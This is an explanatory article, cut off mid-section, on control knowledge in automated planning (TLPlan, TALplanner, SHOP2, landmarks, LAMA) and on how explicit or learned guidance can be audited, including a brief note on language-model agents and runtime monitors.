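# Explicit and learned control knowledge in AI planning and agent oversight

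## What control knowledge is and what it means to audit it

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. A planner, the program that does this, needs a description of the world it acts in and, on all but the smallest problems, guidance about where to look for a solution. Researchers call that guidance control knowledge. People can write it as rules, a program can extract it from solved problems, and in recent systems much of it exists only as numbers inside a trained neural network. Anyone who has to check what a system will do needs to know which form its guidance takes, because written rules and trained networks have to be inspected differently.

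### A planning problem

The usual teaching example is the blocks world, which consists of a table, some blocks and a robot hand that can hold one block at a time. In one problem with three blocks, C starts on A, and A and B start on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

A state is a list of the facts that are true at one moment. In *Control Intensive Planning*, Bacchus describes blocks-world states with five kinds of fact: on(x,y), ontable(x), clear(x) (nothing is on top of x), holding(x) and handempty. The starting state is on(C,A), ontable(A), ontable(B), clear(B), clear(C), handempty. The goal is a shorter list, on(A,B) and on(B,C), and any state that contains both facts satisfies it.

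The hand has four actions: pick up a block from the table, put a block down on the table, stack a block on another, and unstack a block from another. Each action has preconditions, which must be true beforehand, and effects, which are the facts it adds and deletes. For unstack(C,A) the preconditions are on(C,A), clear(C) and handempty. The action deletes all three and adds holding(C) and clear(A). A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold just before it is carried out and the final state contains the goal. The shortest plan here has six steps: unstack C from A, put C down, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, and stack A on B.

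A blind search, which has no guidance, tries every applicable action in every state it reaches. From this start there are 142 sequences of six actions, and exactly one of them ends at the goal. There are 24,274 sequences of twelve actions. In general, if there are about *b* choices at each step and the solution is *d* steps away, there are on the order of *b*^*d* sequences to search. A planner can save work by storing the states it has already visited, but the number of states also grows quickly, from 22 with three blocks to about 105 million with ten.

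Jiménez, de la Rosa and colleagues (2012), in *A review of machine learning for automated planning*, report that before the mid-1990s planners could not produce plans of more than ten actions in an acceptable time. This changed with a better kind of heuristic, a function that estimates how far a state is from the goal. The most common one solves a simplified problem in which actions add facts but never delete any. For the three-block start it gives five actions, one too few, because in the simplified problem the hand still counts as empty after lifting C and never has to put it down. Planners can compute such estimates for any domain and, using them, often find hundred-action plans in seconds. However, Jiménez and colleagues list the blocks world among the domains that become hard for these general-purpose planners when there are many objects.

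### The domain model and the forms of control knowledge

Everything in the example up to the blind search belongs to the domain model, which describes a domain's objects, facts and actions, including each action's preconditions and effects. Control knowledge is guidance about how to search or decide, given that model. If the model wrongly allows the hand to lift a block from the middle of a tower, the planner will return plans that fail in the world. If only the control knowledge is wrong, and the planner still checks every precondition, any plan it returns will work, but the planner may take far too long to find one or may find none.

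At the 2002 International Planning Competition, planners with domain-specific control knowledge ran orders of magnitude faster than the best planners without it. But control knowledge is usually harder to write than the domain model because, as Jiménez and colleagues point out, the person writing it has to understand both the task and the planner's search algorithm.

Rich and Knight (1991), in *Artificial intelligence*, a standard textbook, list four forms that such knowledge takes. In the blocks world they look like this:

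- Which states to prefer: favor a state in which more blocks already stand where the goal needs them.
- Which rule to apply in a given situation ("rule" here means an available action): when the hand holds a block whose final place is not ready, put it on the table.
- Which subgoal to pursue first: put B on C before putting A on B.
- Which sequences of rules are useful: treat "unstack, then put down" as a single step for clearing a block.

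The order of subgoals matters even in a problem this small. A planner that first puts A on B has to take A off again, because the hand cannot lift B while A is on top of it.

Useful action sequences sit on the border between the two kinds of knowledge. Planning researchers call them macro-actions. A macro-action has its own preconditions and effects, so an engineer can add it to the domain model, where any planner can use it. It makes the search shallower, because one step replaces two, but also wider, because every state offers more choices. With enough macro-actions, the planner becomes slower than it was without them, which the literature calls the utility problem. The problem applies to other control knowledge too. *Acquiring effective search control rules*, a paper on the PRODIGY planner, requires a rule to save more time than it takes to test whether the rule applies.

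### Pruning and preference

A preference only changes the order in which a planner tries its options, while a pruning rule permanently removes an option and everything that could have followed from it.

Kvarnström (2019), in the lecture slides *Domain-Configurable Planning*, tests the advice "never undo a part of the goal that is already achieved" on two domains. The advice is plainly right in a delivery problem, since picking up a crate that has already reached its destination achieves nothing. It is wrong in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, because a disk on the correct peg sometimes has to move to free the disk beneath it. It can also fail with three blocks. Suppose the goal is the same as before, but A starts on B, and B and C are on the table. Half the goal is already true, and the only way to achieve the other half is to take A off B. The advice leaves this problem with no solution if it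 is used as a pruning rule, but only slows the planner down if it is used as a preference, because the planner tries moving C, without success, before returning to the option it had postponed.

A planner is complete if it finds a solution for every solvable problem in its stated class. Adding a preference to a complete search over finitely many states leaves it complete, though the planner must keep all the postponed options in memory. Adding a pruning rule may make the search incomplete, because a single mistake can cut off every path to the goal. Kvarnström gives this as the reason good pruning rules that work in every domain are hard to find.

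Some pruning is provably safe. Suppose a planner has found a plan of cost 4 and is looking for a cheaper one. It reaches a state at cost 1, and a heuristic that never overestimates puts the remaining cost at 4. Every plan through that state costs at least 5, so the planner can drop the state without missing a cheaper plan. Showing that a domain-specific rule is safe requires an argument about that domain. One of Kvarnström's blocks-world rules forbids placing a block on any tower that will have to be taken apart later. This is safe because the planner can always put the block on the table instead. If the table had room for only three blocks, the argument would fail, and the rule might remove the only solutions. TLPlan, a planner built around written pruning rules, depends on the people who write those rules to get such arguments right.

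The choice matters more when guidance is learned, because a learner generalizes from limited examples and will sometimes generalize badly. According to Jiménez and colleagues, early systems that learned control rules often failed to solve a problem because one imperfect rule had excluded the solution. Later systems tended to use what they had learned as advice in a search, alongside a general heuristic, so a mistake slowed the search but did not prevent it from finding the solution.

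### Three ways of holding guidance

People write some guidance by hand, such as Kvarnström's tower rule. Davis's *Reasoning About Control* describes another example, meta-rules for expert systems (programs that solve problems with rules taken from human specialists). A meta-rule states a strategy for choosing among the other rules.

Other guidance is learned but still takes the form of rules a person can read. PRODIGY and Soar, two problem-solving systems of the 1980s, learned such rules. Jiménez and colleagues give a small example, a policy that maps situations to actions. If block x belongs on block y, and y is clear and already well placed, the planner stacks x on y. Otherwise, it takes blocks off their towers and puts them on the table. A block is well placed when it is on the right block, or on the table if it belongs there, and everything beneath it is also well placed. This is a general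 policy, meaning that it covers every problem in the domain, and a planner can follow it without search.

The remaining possibility is embedded guidance, which exists only in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In one intermediate case, a method that Jiménez and colleagues review corrects a standard heuristic by adding a weighted sum, Σ *w*ᵢ*f*ᵢ. Each *f*ᵢ is a feature of the situation defined in symbols, and regression on solved problems sets each weight *w*ᵢ. A person can look up what every feature means and still have little idea why the total favors one state over another. Jiménez and colleagues consider poor readability the main weakness of learned heuristics. A deep neural network is even harder to read because training also produces the features, which come without definitions.

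Guidance such as the blocks-world policy can be both learned and explicit. "Learned" describes where the guidance came from, while "explicit" means that it is stored as rules, formulas, code or text that a person can read, whoever or whatever wrote it. Often the policy is also partly handmade. When Roni Khardon's L2ACT system learned blocks-world policies in the 1990s, a person had to supply concepts such as "above" and "in place". The learned policies did not carry over well to larger problems, so a learned rule can be readable and still be wrong.

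### Four questions for an audit

An audit examines the guidance itself, by reading, proof, test or intervention, and does not stop at the outcomes it produced. Outcomes alone can mislead. The rule against undoing achieved goals causes no trouble in the first three-block problem, where the shortest plan never undoes anything. A tester who ran only that problem would pass a rule that makes the second one unsolvable. Four questions go further:

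1. Can a person read the guidance?
2. Can anyone prove a property of it?
3. Can an auditor trace a decision to the part of the guidance that caused it?
4. Can an engineer edit it and predict the effect?

Readability is the easiest requirement of an audit to grant and the easiest to overrate. A reader can take in three rules as a whole but not three thousand, even if each rule is clear by itself. The reader also needs to understand the terms the rules use. The blocks-world policy is short only because most of its content is in the definition of a well-placed block.

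A proof can also show that that policy works for any number of blocks, which no number of test runs could establish. Assume that the goal fixes the place of every block and that the policy never lifts a block that is already well placed. Then each block moves at most twice, once to the table and once to its final position. Until the goal holds, a useful move is always available: either a misplaced block on top of a tower can come down, or all the misplaced blocks stand alone on the table and at least one of them has its destination ready. Since each move takes two actions, the policy solves every such problem with *n* blocks in at most 4*n* actions.

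Tracing has a longer history in expert systems than in planning. When users asked MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on bacterial infections, why it needed a piece of information, it could name the goal it was working on and the rule that required the answer. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes what happened when researchers tried to use the same rules to teach medical students. The medical facts were explicit, but much of the strategy, such as what to consider first and why, was implicit in the order of the rules and their conditions. MYCIN could cite the rule it was using but could not explain the order. This seems to me the most useful warning in the early literature, because part of the control knowledge was hidden even though every rule was open to inspection.

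Writing the strategy down separately also makes a system easier to change. *Additional Knowledge Structures*, a chapter on MYCIN's later development, lists help with modifying an existing system as one use of such "knowledge about knowledge". Kvarnström gives an example of predictable edits in a planner that routes airline passengers. Without guidance, the planner had passengers leaving planes wherever they could and boarding planes in cities where they already wanted to be. Two rules stopped this. The planes still flew to pointless destinations, so another rule limited them to cities where someone wanted to get on or off, or where the plane had to finish. Each rule addressed a fault visible in the previous plan. Edits are less predictable when the result depends on the order in which rules fire, and even less predictable in a neural network, where the same weights take part in many unrelated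 decisions.

A language-model agent raises all four questions at once. It combines a neural network trained on text with software that turns the network's output into actions, such as running a command or sending an email. Its guidance is in the written instructions, the weights and the surrounding software. The instructions are explicit, and anyone with access can read and edit them, but their effect on behavior depends on the weights that process them. The weights hold embedded guidance from training. The software determines which tools the agent can use, and may include a runtime monitor, a separate program that checks each action against rules and can block it. The agent usually has no separate domain model. The same weights encode both what a command does and when to use it, so when an agent deletes the wrong file, an auditor may not be able to tell whether the fault lay in its model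 of the command or in its guidance about using it.

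## Written rules that discard bad paths

TLPlan is a planner that takes its control knowledge from the user, as a formula describing acceptable sequences of states. It searches forward from the starting state, like the blind search in the three-block problem, but stops extending a sequence once it violates the formula in a way that no continuation could repair. Bacchus and Kabanza (2000), in *Using temporal logics to express search control knowledge for planning*, wanted people to be able to write such formulas without knowing how the planner searches. The formulas therefore mention only things in the domain, such as blocks and towers. PRODIGY's rules also refer to the planner's own choices, such as which goal it is currently working on.

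### Rules about sequences of states

An ordinary formula such as on(A,B) is true or false in a single state. A rule about plans has to connect one state with later ones, and for this TLPlan uses a temporal logic with four extra operators:

- **next** f: f is true in the following state.
- **always** f: f is true now and in every later state.
- **eventually** f: f is true now or in some later state.
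- f **until** g: g is true now or in some later state, and f is true in every state before that.

For example, the formula always (on(B,C) → (on(B,C) until on(A,B))) means that whenever B is on C, it stays there until A is on B. The arrow stands for "implies". The logic describes infinite sequences, so Bacchus and Kabanza treat the last state of a plan as repeating forever.

Useful rules also depend on the goal, which they can refer to with GOAL(f). This is true if f holds in every state that satisfies the goal. In the three-block problem, GOAL(on(A,B)) is true and GOAL(on(C,A)) is false. If the goal could be any formula, TLPlan would need a theorem prover to evaluate GOAL(f). So when a rule uses GOAL, TLPlan accepts only a list of facts as the goal and checks whether f is in the list.

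### The good-tower rule

People who solve blocks-world problems by hand soon notice that they can build each tower from the bottom up and never need to take apart a section that is already right. Bacchus and Kabanza use this idea to define good and bad towers. A clear block tops a good tower if the goal does not require the hand to hold it and nothing from that block down to the table conflicts with the goal. A clear block that fails either condition tops a bad tower. A block conflicts with the goal if, for example, it stands on the wrong block, or on the table when the goal puts it somewhere else. A tower of blocks that the goal never mentions is therefore good.

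They then build the rule in three stages. Each stage applies always, and to every clear block x:

1. Keep good towers. If x tops a good tower, then in the next state x is still clear or has a block on it that tops a good tower.
2. Add nothing to bad towers. If x tops a bad tower, then in the next state nothing is on x.
3. Do not pick up a block before its destination is ready. If x is on the table, the goal puts it on y, and y does not yet top a good tower, then in the next state the hand is not holding x.

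The second stage is the tower rule described earlier, which saves work because any block added to a bad tower will have to be removed. If a single block stands on the table but belongs elsewhere, the third stage stops the planner from picking it up until there is somewhere useful to put it. The first two stages would allow the move at any time because such a block is itself a bad tower.

### Checking the rule during search

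At each state, TLPlan first tests whether it has reached the goal. If it has not, it applies a procedure called progression, which takes the current formula and the current state and works out what the rest of the sequence still has to satisfy. There is one clause for each kind of formula:

| Formula f | Result of progressing f through the current state |
|---|---|
| f has no temporal operator | TRUE if f holds in the state, otherwise FALSE |
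| g and h | the result for g and the result for h |
| not g | the negation of the result for g |
| next g | g |
| g until h | the result for h, or (the result for g and f itself) |
| eventually g | the result for g, or f itself |
| always g | the result for g, and f itself |
| for every x in a finite set, g | the results for each x, joined by "and" |
| for some x in a finite set, g | the results for each x, joined by "or" |

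The clause for "next" removes the operator, since a requirement on the next state applies to the current state once the planner gets there. The clause for "always" tests g now and carries the whole formula forward so that the planner tests g again in the next state. For "g until h", either h must be true now, or g must be true now and the whole formula carries forward. TLPlan simplifies the result as it goes, so "FALSE and anything" becomes FALSE. It then attaches the resulting formula to every state that one more action can reach.

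In the first three-block problem, two blocks are clear at the start, B and C. Both top bad towers, because B is on the table but belongs on C, and C stands on A, which belongs on B. The first stage of the rule therefore demands nothing. The second demands that nothing be on B or C in the next state. The third applies to B, whose destination is not ready. Progression through the starting state gives:

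nothing is on B, and nothing is on C, and not holding(B), and *the original rule*

The hand has two possible actions. If it picks up B, the new state contains holding(B). Progression turns "not holding(B)" into FALSE, which makes the whole conjunction FALSE, and TLPlan drops the branch. If the hand lifts C off A instead, all the conditions hold and the search continues. The rule then allows only one action at each of the next two steps, first putting C on the table and then picking up B. After that, the only alternative to the right action is putting the held block back on the table, which leads to a state the planner has already visited.

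In this example, an auditor can easily trace the branch's removal to a specific rule and block. The part that became FALSE was "not holding(B)", which came from the third stage applied to block B.

Bacchus and Kabanza prove that a sequence satisfies a formula exactly when the rest of the sequence, from the next state on, satisfies the progressed formula. If progression returns FALSE, no continuation can satisfy the rule. However, progression can miss a path that can no longer satisfy the rule. If a rule requires "eventually f" and f is impossible, progression carries the requirement forward forever, because detecting the impossibility would again take a theorem prover. Missing such a path slows the search but does not discard a valid plan.

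### How much the rules help

Bacchus and Kabanza tested TLPlan on random blocks-world problems, ten for each number of blocks. Each stage of the rule made the search faster. With all three, TLPlan solved problems with 100 blocks in about eight minutes, while the limit for rival planners was around 11 or 12 blocks. It never backtracked, and its plans were at most twice as long as the shortest possible. When Bacchus and Kabanza switched to a slower search that guarantees the shortest plan, the full rule raised the practical limit from about 6 blocks to 18. The rivals included Blackbox and IPP, the best performers at the 1998 planning competition, and they ran on a faster machine with twice the memory. However, they had no control knowledge, while TLPlan used a person's insight into the problem.

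In the logistics domain, trucks carry packages within cities and planes carry them between cities. Blackbox ran short of memory on the larger problems, so Bacchus and Kabanza also used 30 problems that came with the Blackbox software, along with the times its developers had recorded. The developers had used another machine, which had enough memory and seemed slightly faster. TLPlan was faster on all 30 problems, by a median factor of close to 60, so a modest difference between the machines hardly matters. On the easiest problem, TLPlan took 0.26 seconds and Blackbox took 0.58. On log009, which had one of the widest gaps, TLPlan found a 70-step plan in 3.8 seconds, while Blackbox took 1,609 seconds to find a 121-step plan.

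Huang, Selman and Kautz point out in *Control Knowledge in Planning* (1999) that Blackbox looks for plans that take few time steps, and that several vehicles can move in one step. A plan with 121 actions may therefore finish sooner than one with 70.

TALplanner, a Swedish system inspired by TLPlan, shows that much also depends on the software that applies the rules. The example in Doherty and Kvarnström (2000), *TALplanner*, is a robot that carries objects between rooms. One rule keeps the robot in a room while it is carrying something that belongs there, and another lets it pick up an object only if the goal places that object in a different room. The first version of TALplanner used progression. A later version evaluates the formulas directly and, before the search starts, turns parts of them into extra preconditions on actions. These preconditions block an action before it creates a bad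 state, whereas TLPlan has to create the state before it can reject it.

Doherty and Kvarnström compared the planners on 30 logistics problems from the 1998 competition, a different set from Blackbox's. TLPlan needed more than 60,000 seconds for the largest problem it could solve. TALplanner solved the same problem in 15.4 seconds with progression and 0.39 seconds with direct evaluation. The progression version used the same formulas as TLPlan, so its nearly 4,000-fold speedup came from the implementation, not from better guidance. In the blocks world, the direct-evaluation version solved a problem with 5,000 blocks in under 20 seconds. In a longer paper, also called *TALplanner*, Kvarnström and Doherty (2001) observe that in many common test domains a few simple rules remove enough of the search space for a depth-first search to handle the rest, sometimes without backtracking.

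During preprocessing, TALplanner can use assertions to simplify rules. Assertions are conditions the user declares true in every reachable state, such as that the robot is never in two rooms at once. If an assertion is false, the simplified rule may prune different paths from the rule the user wrote, so an auditor also has the assertions to check.

The 2002 International Planning Competition put both planners up against automatic ones on problems that its organizers had chosen. Long and Fox (2011), in *The 3rd International Planning Competition*, report these totals for the three planners with hand-written knowledge and the three automatic planners that solved the most:

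| Planner | Control knowledge | Solved | Attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLPlan | hand-written | 894 | 894 |
| TALplanner | hand-written | 610 | 610 |
| SHOP2 | hand-written | 899 | 904 |
| LPG | automatic | 372 | 428 |
| MIPS | automatic | 331 | 508 |
| FF | automatic | 237 | 284 |

SHOP2 uses written methods for splitting tasks into smaller ones. The organizers gave the hand-tailored planners an extra set of larger problems, so the totals are not directly comparable. Long and Fox therefore compared the best planners of each kind on about 100 smaller problems at each of four levels of difficulty. The hand-tailored planners were consistently faster at every level, but their plans were not consistently better. TALplanner produced shorter parallel plans than LPG at the simplest level, while LPG produced better plans than TLPlan when actions had fixed durations. There was no significant difference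 in plan quality at the other two levels.

Written knowledge did greatly improve plans in one special set of problems, in which satellites collect data. The stated goals were almost trivial, but the score depended on how much data the satellites collected. FF met the goals with short plans that collected none. TLPlan and SHOP2 scored far higher because the people who prepared them had understood what the score rewarded.

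The competition is good evidence that people with suitable software and time to prepare can make planning much faster, but Long and Fox could not tell how much of the gain came from the written rules and how much from the planners. They were also puzzled by the speed advantage, because in several of the simplest domains the rules seemed to prune no more states than FF's automatic heuristic.

### Adding rules and changing the domain

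Bacchus and Kabanza claim that their rules are modular, meaning that a user can add a formula without affecting what the earlier ones do. This is true in a strict sense because TLPlan joins its rules with "and", so a path that one rule excludes stays excluded whatever else the user adds. An engineer can therefore correct one fault at a time, as in the airline example.

But even when each rule keeps its meaning, the rules together can exclude every plan. Suppose that C is on A, B is on the table, and the goal is for A to be clear and the hand empty. The planner can satisfy the rule "always not ontable(C)" by moving C onto B, and it can satisfy the rule "always not on(C,B)" by putting C on the table. With both rules in force, the only place for C is back on A, so TLPlan returns failure, just as it would for a problem that has no solution. Bacchus and Kabanza state that to avoid this, at least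 one plan must satisfy the whole formula whenever a plan exists. They leave the user to ensure this, so anyone who adds a rule has to consider all the others.

Shared definitions also limit modularity. All three stages of the blocks-world rule use the definition of a good tower, so changing it changes what every stage prunes.

Long and Fox included a domain called Depots in the 2002 competition, which tested whether rules from different domains can be combined. It joins the logistics domain to the blocks world by having trucks deliver crates that hoists must then stack. Good rules already existed for each part, but it was not obvious that they would work together. The hand-tailored planners solved these problems easily, which is encouraging, although the results do not show how much the entrants had to rewrite the rules.

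A small change to the domain can make a sound rule wrong. Bacchus and Kabanza tried the case mentioned earlier, a table with room for only three blocks. Suppose that B, D and E fill the table, A is on B, and the only goal is for A to be on the table. The hand's four actions are the same as before, except that putting a block on the table now requires a free space. Four actions achieve the goal: pick up D, stack it on E, lift A off B, and put A on the table.

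The original rule excludes this plan at the first step. The goal does not mention D or E, so each is a good tower, and the first stage forbids picking up either of them. Lifting A first does not help, because the table is still full and A cannot go on B, D or E. Each of those is a good tower by itself, and A would spoil it. The rule now makes an easy problem unsolvable, but a reader could not tell this from its wording, which has not changed.

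Bacchus and Kabanza fix the definition so that a block on the table whose position the goal doesn't specify counts as good only if every block that the goal puts on the table is already there. The planner can then pick up D, but B, D and E now all count as bad towers, and the second stage forbids stacking D on anything. That stage must therefore be removed too, and their rules for the limited table omit it.

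Bacchus and Kabanza offer two replacements. The simpler one keeps good towers and moves a block to its final place whenever it can. This helps a lot on small problems, but it gives the planner no guidance when no block can go to its final place. The other also directs the planner to uncover the next block it needs or to clear a place for it. It solves problems without backtracking, but it takes several pages with its helper functions. They acknowledge that it is close to a program for this one domain. It is still explicit guidance, but it takes much more work to check than three short rules.

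### The cost of writing rules and moving them to other planners

Bacchus and Kabanza admit that their evidence that people can write good rules is mostly anecdotal. Undergraduates at the University of Waterloo used TLPlan for course projects, generally in their first AI class. One student wrote a car pool planner that produced plans of about 50 steps in about a minute. Its rules removed over 80% of the states the search generated. Rules also carry over between similar domains. For example, "Do not drive to a place where there is nothing to do" is useful for almost any delivery problem.

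Long and Fox hoped to measure the effort of writing rules at the 2002 competition but found no useful way to do it. The entrants had about two months to study the domains, write rules and test them, and at least one said the results would have been significantly worse with less time. Doherty and Kvarnström expect rules to be easy to write in many domains and quite complex in others. Nobody in this early work seems to have had a good estimate of the effort, so it is hard to say when the gain in speed justifies it.

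If rules describe only the domain, it should be possible to write them once and use them in a different planner. Huang and colleagues tried this with TLPlan's rules and Blackbox. Blackbox does not move forward from state to state. It fixes a number of time steps, expresses the whole problem as one large logical formula, and looks for values that make the formula true. They sorted the rules into three categories:

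- Some depend only on the starting state and the goal, such as "do not unload a package from a plane in the wrong city". Blackbox can apply these by deleting actions before the search, or by adding constraints.
- Others also depend on the current state, such as "do not move a plane while it holds a package for this city". These become additional constraints.
- The rest need a concept whose truth changes during the plan, such as whether some package at an airport still needs a plane. Translating these produced formulas too large for the solver on all but the smallest problems.

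Even without the last category, the rules cut the time on the hardest problem, logistics-e, from almost an hour to 60 seconds. On smaller problems they made little difference. In planners like Blackbox, a rule's effect on speed is hard to predict, even when its meaning stays the same. On logistics-2, Blackbox took 406 seconds without rules, more than 7,200 when it used rules from the first category to delete actions, and 270 with the same rules written as constraints. Huang and colleagues suspect that the deletions removed clauses that helped the solver draw conclusions. Son, Baral and colleagues, who added similar rules to a planner based on logic programming, also warn in *Domain-Dependent Knowledge in Answer Set Planning* that an added rule may not reduce the search.

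With the rules added, Blackbox was still slower than TLPlan on most problems, which disappointed Huang and colleagues until they looked at the plans. On logistics-e, TLPlan's plan had 89 actions spread over 24 time steps, while Blackbox's had 107 actions in 15. On the larger problems, TLPlan sometimes used a single plane to deliver every package, partly because its search always tried the planes in the same order. When Huang and colleagues randomized that order, TLPlan's plan for logistics-2 shrank from 29 time steps to 16, compared with 11 for Blackbox. The rules also contributed. One of them keeps a plane at an airport as long as any package there still needs a flight, so the plane cannot leave a package for another plane to collect later. A person reading this rule could easily see only a ban on wasted trips and miss that it also delays deliveries when several planes are available.

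## Written methods for ordering and splitting goals

A pruning rule keeps a planner off bad paths. People who know a domain usually also know what to do first and how to break a big job into smaller ones. The three-block problem with C on A shows why a planner also needs this kind of guidance.

### The Sussman anomaly

Researchers call that problem the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, who described it in his doctoral research in the 1970s. Its goals are A on B and B on C. Many planners of the period worked on one goal until it was true and then turned to the next. Here that goes wrong in either order:

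- **A on B first.** The planner moves C to the table and stacks A on B, which takes four actions. B is now under A, so the planner has to take A off again before it can put B on C. It then stacks A on B a second time, for a total of ten actions.
- **B on C first.** This takes two actions, but A is now at the bottom of a tower of three. To reach A, the planner has to take B off C and C off A. It then stacks A on B, with B back on the table, and has to continue as in the other case. The total is fourteen actions.

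The shortest plan, with six actions, never undoes a goal because it clears A before it puts B on C. Clearing A is the first part of getting A onto B, though it is not a stated goal, and the planner has to put B on C before finishing that job. The advice "put B on C before putting A on B" is therefore correct but insufficient, because a planner can follow it by stacking B on C while C is still on A. Useful guidance also has to include clearing A first.

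### Hierarchical task networks

One way to supply such steps is to write down the procedure. A hierarchical task network, or HTN, is a set of tasks with constraints on their order. An HTN planner starts from tasks to carry out rather than facts to make true. A single action performs a primitive task, while a compound task has to be split into subtasks. A method is a written procedure for splitting a compound task, and consists of the task, a precondition, and the subtasks with any ordering constraints.

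SHOP2, one of the hand-tailored planners in the 2002 competition, works this way. The methods below are adapted from an example by Nau, Au and colleagues (2011), in *SHOP2*, with an unloading step added:

| Task | Precondition | Subtasks, in order |
|---|---|---|
| transport package p | p is at x and belongs at y; truck t is available | dispatch t to x; load p; drive t to y; unload p; return t |
| dispatch truck t to x | t is at the depot | reserve t; drive t to x |
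| return truck t | t is away from the depot | drive t to the depot; free t |

Suppose package p1 is at a warehouse and must be delivered to a shop, and truck t1 is at the depot. SHOP2 matches the task "transport p1" to the first method, finds that t1 is available, and replaces the task with five subtasks. It then splits "dispatch" and "return" in the same way until only primitive tasks remain. The plan has seven actions: reserve t1, drive to the warehouse, load p1, drive to the shop, unload p1, drive to the depot, and free t1. If a choice doesn't lead to a plan, SHOP2 backtracks and tries another truck or another method.

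SHOP2 generates actions in the order they will be carried out, so the current state is always available when it tests a precondition. This matters when two packages, p1 and p2, can be handled in either order. After choosing truck t1 for p1, SHOP2 has to split the dispatch task before it can turn to p2. It therefore reserves t1 in the same state in which it checked that t1 was available, and p2 gets a different truck.

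A method can also contain preferences. For example, it can make SHOP2 sort the available trucks by distance and try the nearest one first.

### What a method guarantees and what it rules out

Every plan built from these methods reserves a truck before moving it and brings it back to the depot afterward. An auditor can confirm this by reading the table, without running the planner. Nau and colleagues report a proof that if a set of methods and actions can generate a solution, SHOP2's procedure will find a correct plan.

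That guarantee covers only plans that the methods can generate. If two packages are waiting at the warehouse for the same shop, one truck could take both, but these methods always make a separate trip for each because a reserved truck is not available for another package. No rule forbids sharing a truck, but leaving out a method for it has the same effect. A missing method can also make SHOP2 report failure when the domain model allows a plan, as when no truck can drive the whole way but one could hand the package to another at a halfway point.

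According to Nau and colleagues, TLPlan's formulas describe the parts of the search space to avoid, while methods describe the parts to explore. A missing formula therefore makes the search take longer, but a missing method means the planner can't find some plans. Someone reading the methods would have to notice that one is missing.

Mistakes in the domain model are a separate danger, since a SHOP2 domain description contains the actions as well as the methods. The team behind SHOP, SHOP2's predecessor, wrote its descriptions entirely by hand for the 2000 competition. Errors in two domains led SHOP to return incorrect plans, and the judges disqualified it from both. For SHOP2, the team wrote a program to translate the official action definitions and added the methods by hand.

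*HTN Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) analyzes how the difficulty of HTN planning depends on the restrictions placed on the networks. It proves that without restrictions the existence of a plan is undecidable, meaning that no program can always tell whether a set of methods can solve a given problem. *Hierarchical Planning in the IPC* (2019) compares methods to the rules of a grammar and actions to its words, which helps explain the result. A method can include its own task among its subtasks, so decomposition can go on without limit, as a grammar can generate sentences of any length. Two such tasks with no order between them can interleave their actions, and preconditions can force them to produce the same sequence. Deciding whether a plan exists then amounts to deciding whether two grammars share a sentence, which no algorithm can do in every case.

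Some restrictions make the question decidable. If every method puts its subtasks in a fixed sequence and the objects are fixed, an algorithm can always determine whether a plan exists, though its running time may grow exponentially. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) lists another decidable case, in which every task splits only to a finite depth. *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* shows that the question also becomes decidable if the planner may insert actions that no method mentions. The planner could then add the missing relay between trucks, but an auditor could no longer assume that a plan contains only the steps in the methods.

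People can have a planner generate some procedures instead of writing them all by hand. In *Generalized Planning With Procedural Domain Control Knowledge*, Segovia, Jiménez and Jonsson (2016) used an ordinary planner to compute short programs for subtasks, which larger programs could then call. One five-line example takes an agent from any cell of a grid to the corner by lowering its x-coordinate to zero and then doing the same for y. A person can read this program as easily as a handwritten method.

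### Landmarks

A program can also work out the missing step in the Sussman anomaly from the problem itself. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2011) defines a landmark as a fact that is true at some point in every plan for a problem. Its procedure works backward from the goals. The only way to get A onto B is to stack it there, which requires the hand to hold A. When the hand first picks up A, A is on the table and must be clear. So holding(A) and clear(A) are landmarks.

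Some orders between landmarks hold in every plan. For example, A must be clear just before the hand picks it up. Hoffmann and colleagues call another kind of order "reasonable". It is reasonable to achieve X before Y if a planner that achieves Y first will have to undo it to get X, and will then need Y again. Two reasonable orders apply here:

- B on C comes before A on B, as in the advice above.
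- A clear comes before B on C, because a planner that puts B on C while C is still on A has to take B off again to clear A.

Together they give the order of the six-action plan, and nobody had to know anything about towers to find it.

Identifying landmarks exactly is impractical because deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, as hard in general as deciding whether a plan exists. Programs therefore look for landmarks they can verify quickly. Hoffmann and colleagues remove every action that adds the candidate fact, then check whether a simplified problem, in which actions delete nothing, still has a solution. If it has none, every real plan needs the fact. This test can miss landmarks but never accepts a false one. They found no equivalent test for the orders, so some of the orders may be wrong.

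Forcing a planner to follow a reasonable order can do harm even when the order is correct. In the Towers of Hanoi, such orders hold between nearly all pairs of goals, and enforcing them removes every solution. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore use the orders only as suggestions. Their program gives an ordinary planner the next landmarks as short-term goals, continues from the state the planner reaches, and finally gives it the full goal. In their tests in eight domains, this made the planner FF faster throughout and LPG faster in about half of the domains, though the plans were usually slightly longer.

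*The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2014) points out that the short-term plans in this scheme can lead into a dead end, a state from which the goal cannot be reached. The method then fails on a problem that has a solution. Because the planner cannot go back after acting on a suggestion, the suggestion in effect becomes a pruning rule.

Their planner, LAMA, searches for the original goal throughout and uses landmarks to guide the search. It estimates the distance to the goal by counting the landmarks still to be achieved, including any that it will need again. It also marks an action as preferred if it achieves a landmark that is due next. States reached by preferred actions go into extra queues as well as the regular ones. Whenever the search finds a state with a better estimate than any before, LAMA gives the extra queues priority for the next 1,000 states or so. All other states stay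 in the regular queues, so LAMA uses the landmarks to prioritize states, not to prune them.

LAMA won the 2008 competition's track for planners that look for good plans but need not prove them optimal. When Richter and Westphal tested its parts separately, landmarks moderately improved performance on problems where every action cost the same. Where costs differed, landmarks substantially increased the number of problems solved, largely by making up for the poor guidance of LAMA's other heuristic. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) builds on Richter and Westphal's definitions.

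### Policy sketches

LAMA has to find landmarks again for each new problem, whereas a policy sketch describes the subgoals of a whole domain. Blai Bonet and Hector Geffner introduced sketches in *General Policies, Serializations, and Planning Width* (2020). A sketch consists of rules about features, which are functions that map each state to either a truth value or a non-negative integer.

Their example is a domain called Delivery, in which an agent on a grid carries packages to a target cell one at a time. Two features are enough: H is true when the agent holds a package, and n is the number of undelivered packages. The sketch has two rules:

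- **Pick-up rule:** {not H, n > 0} ↦ {H}
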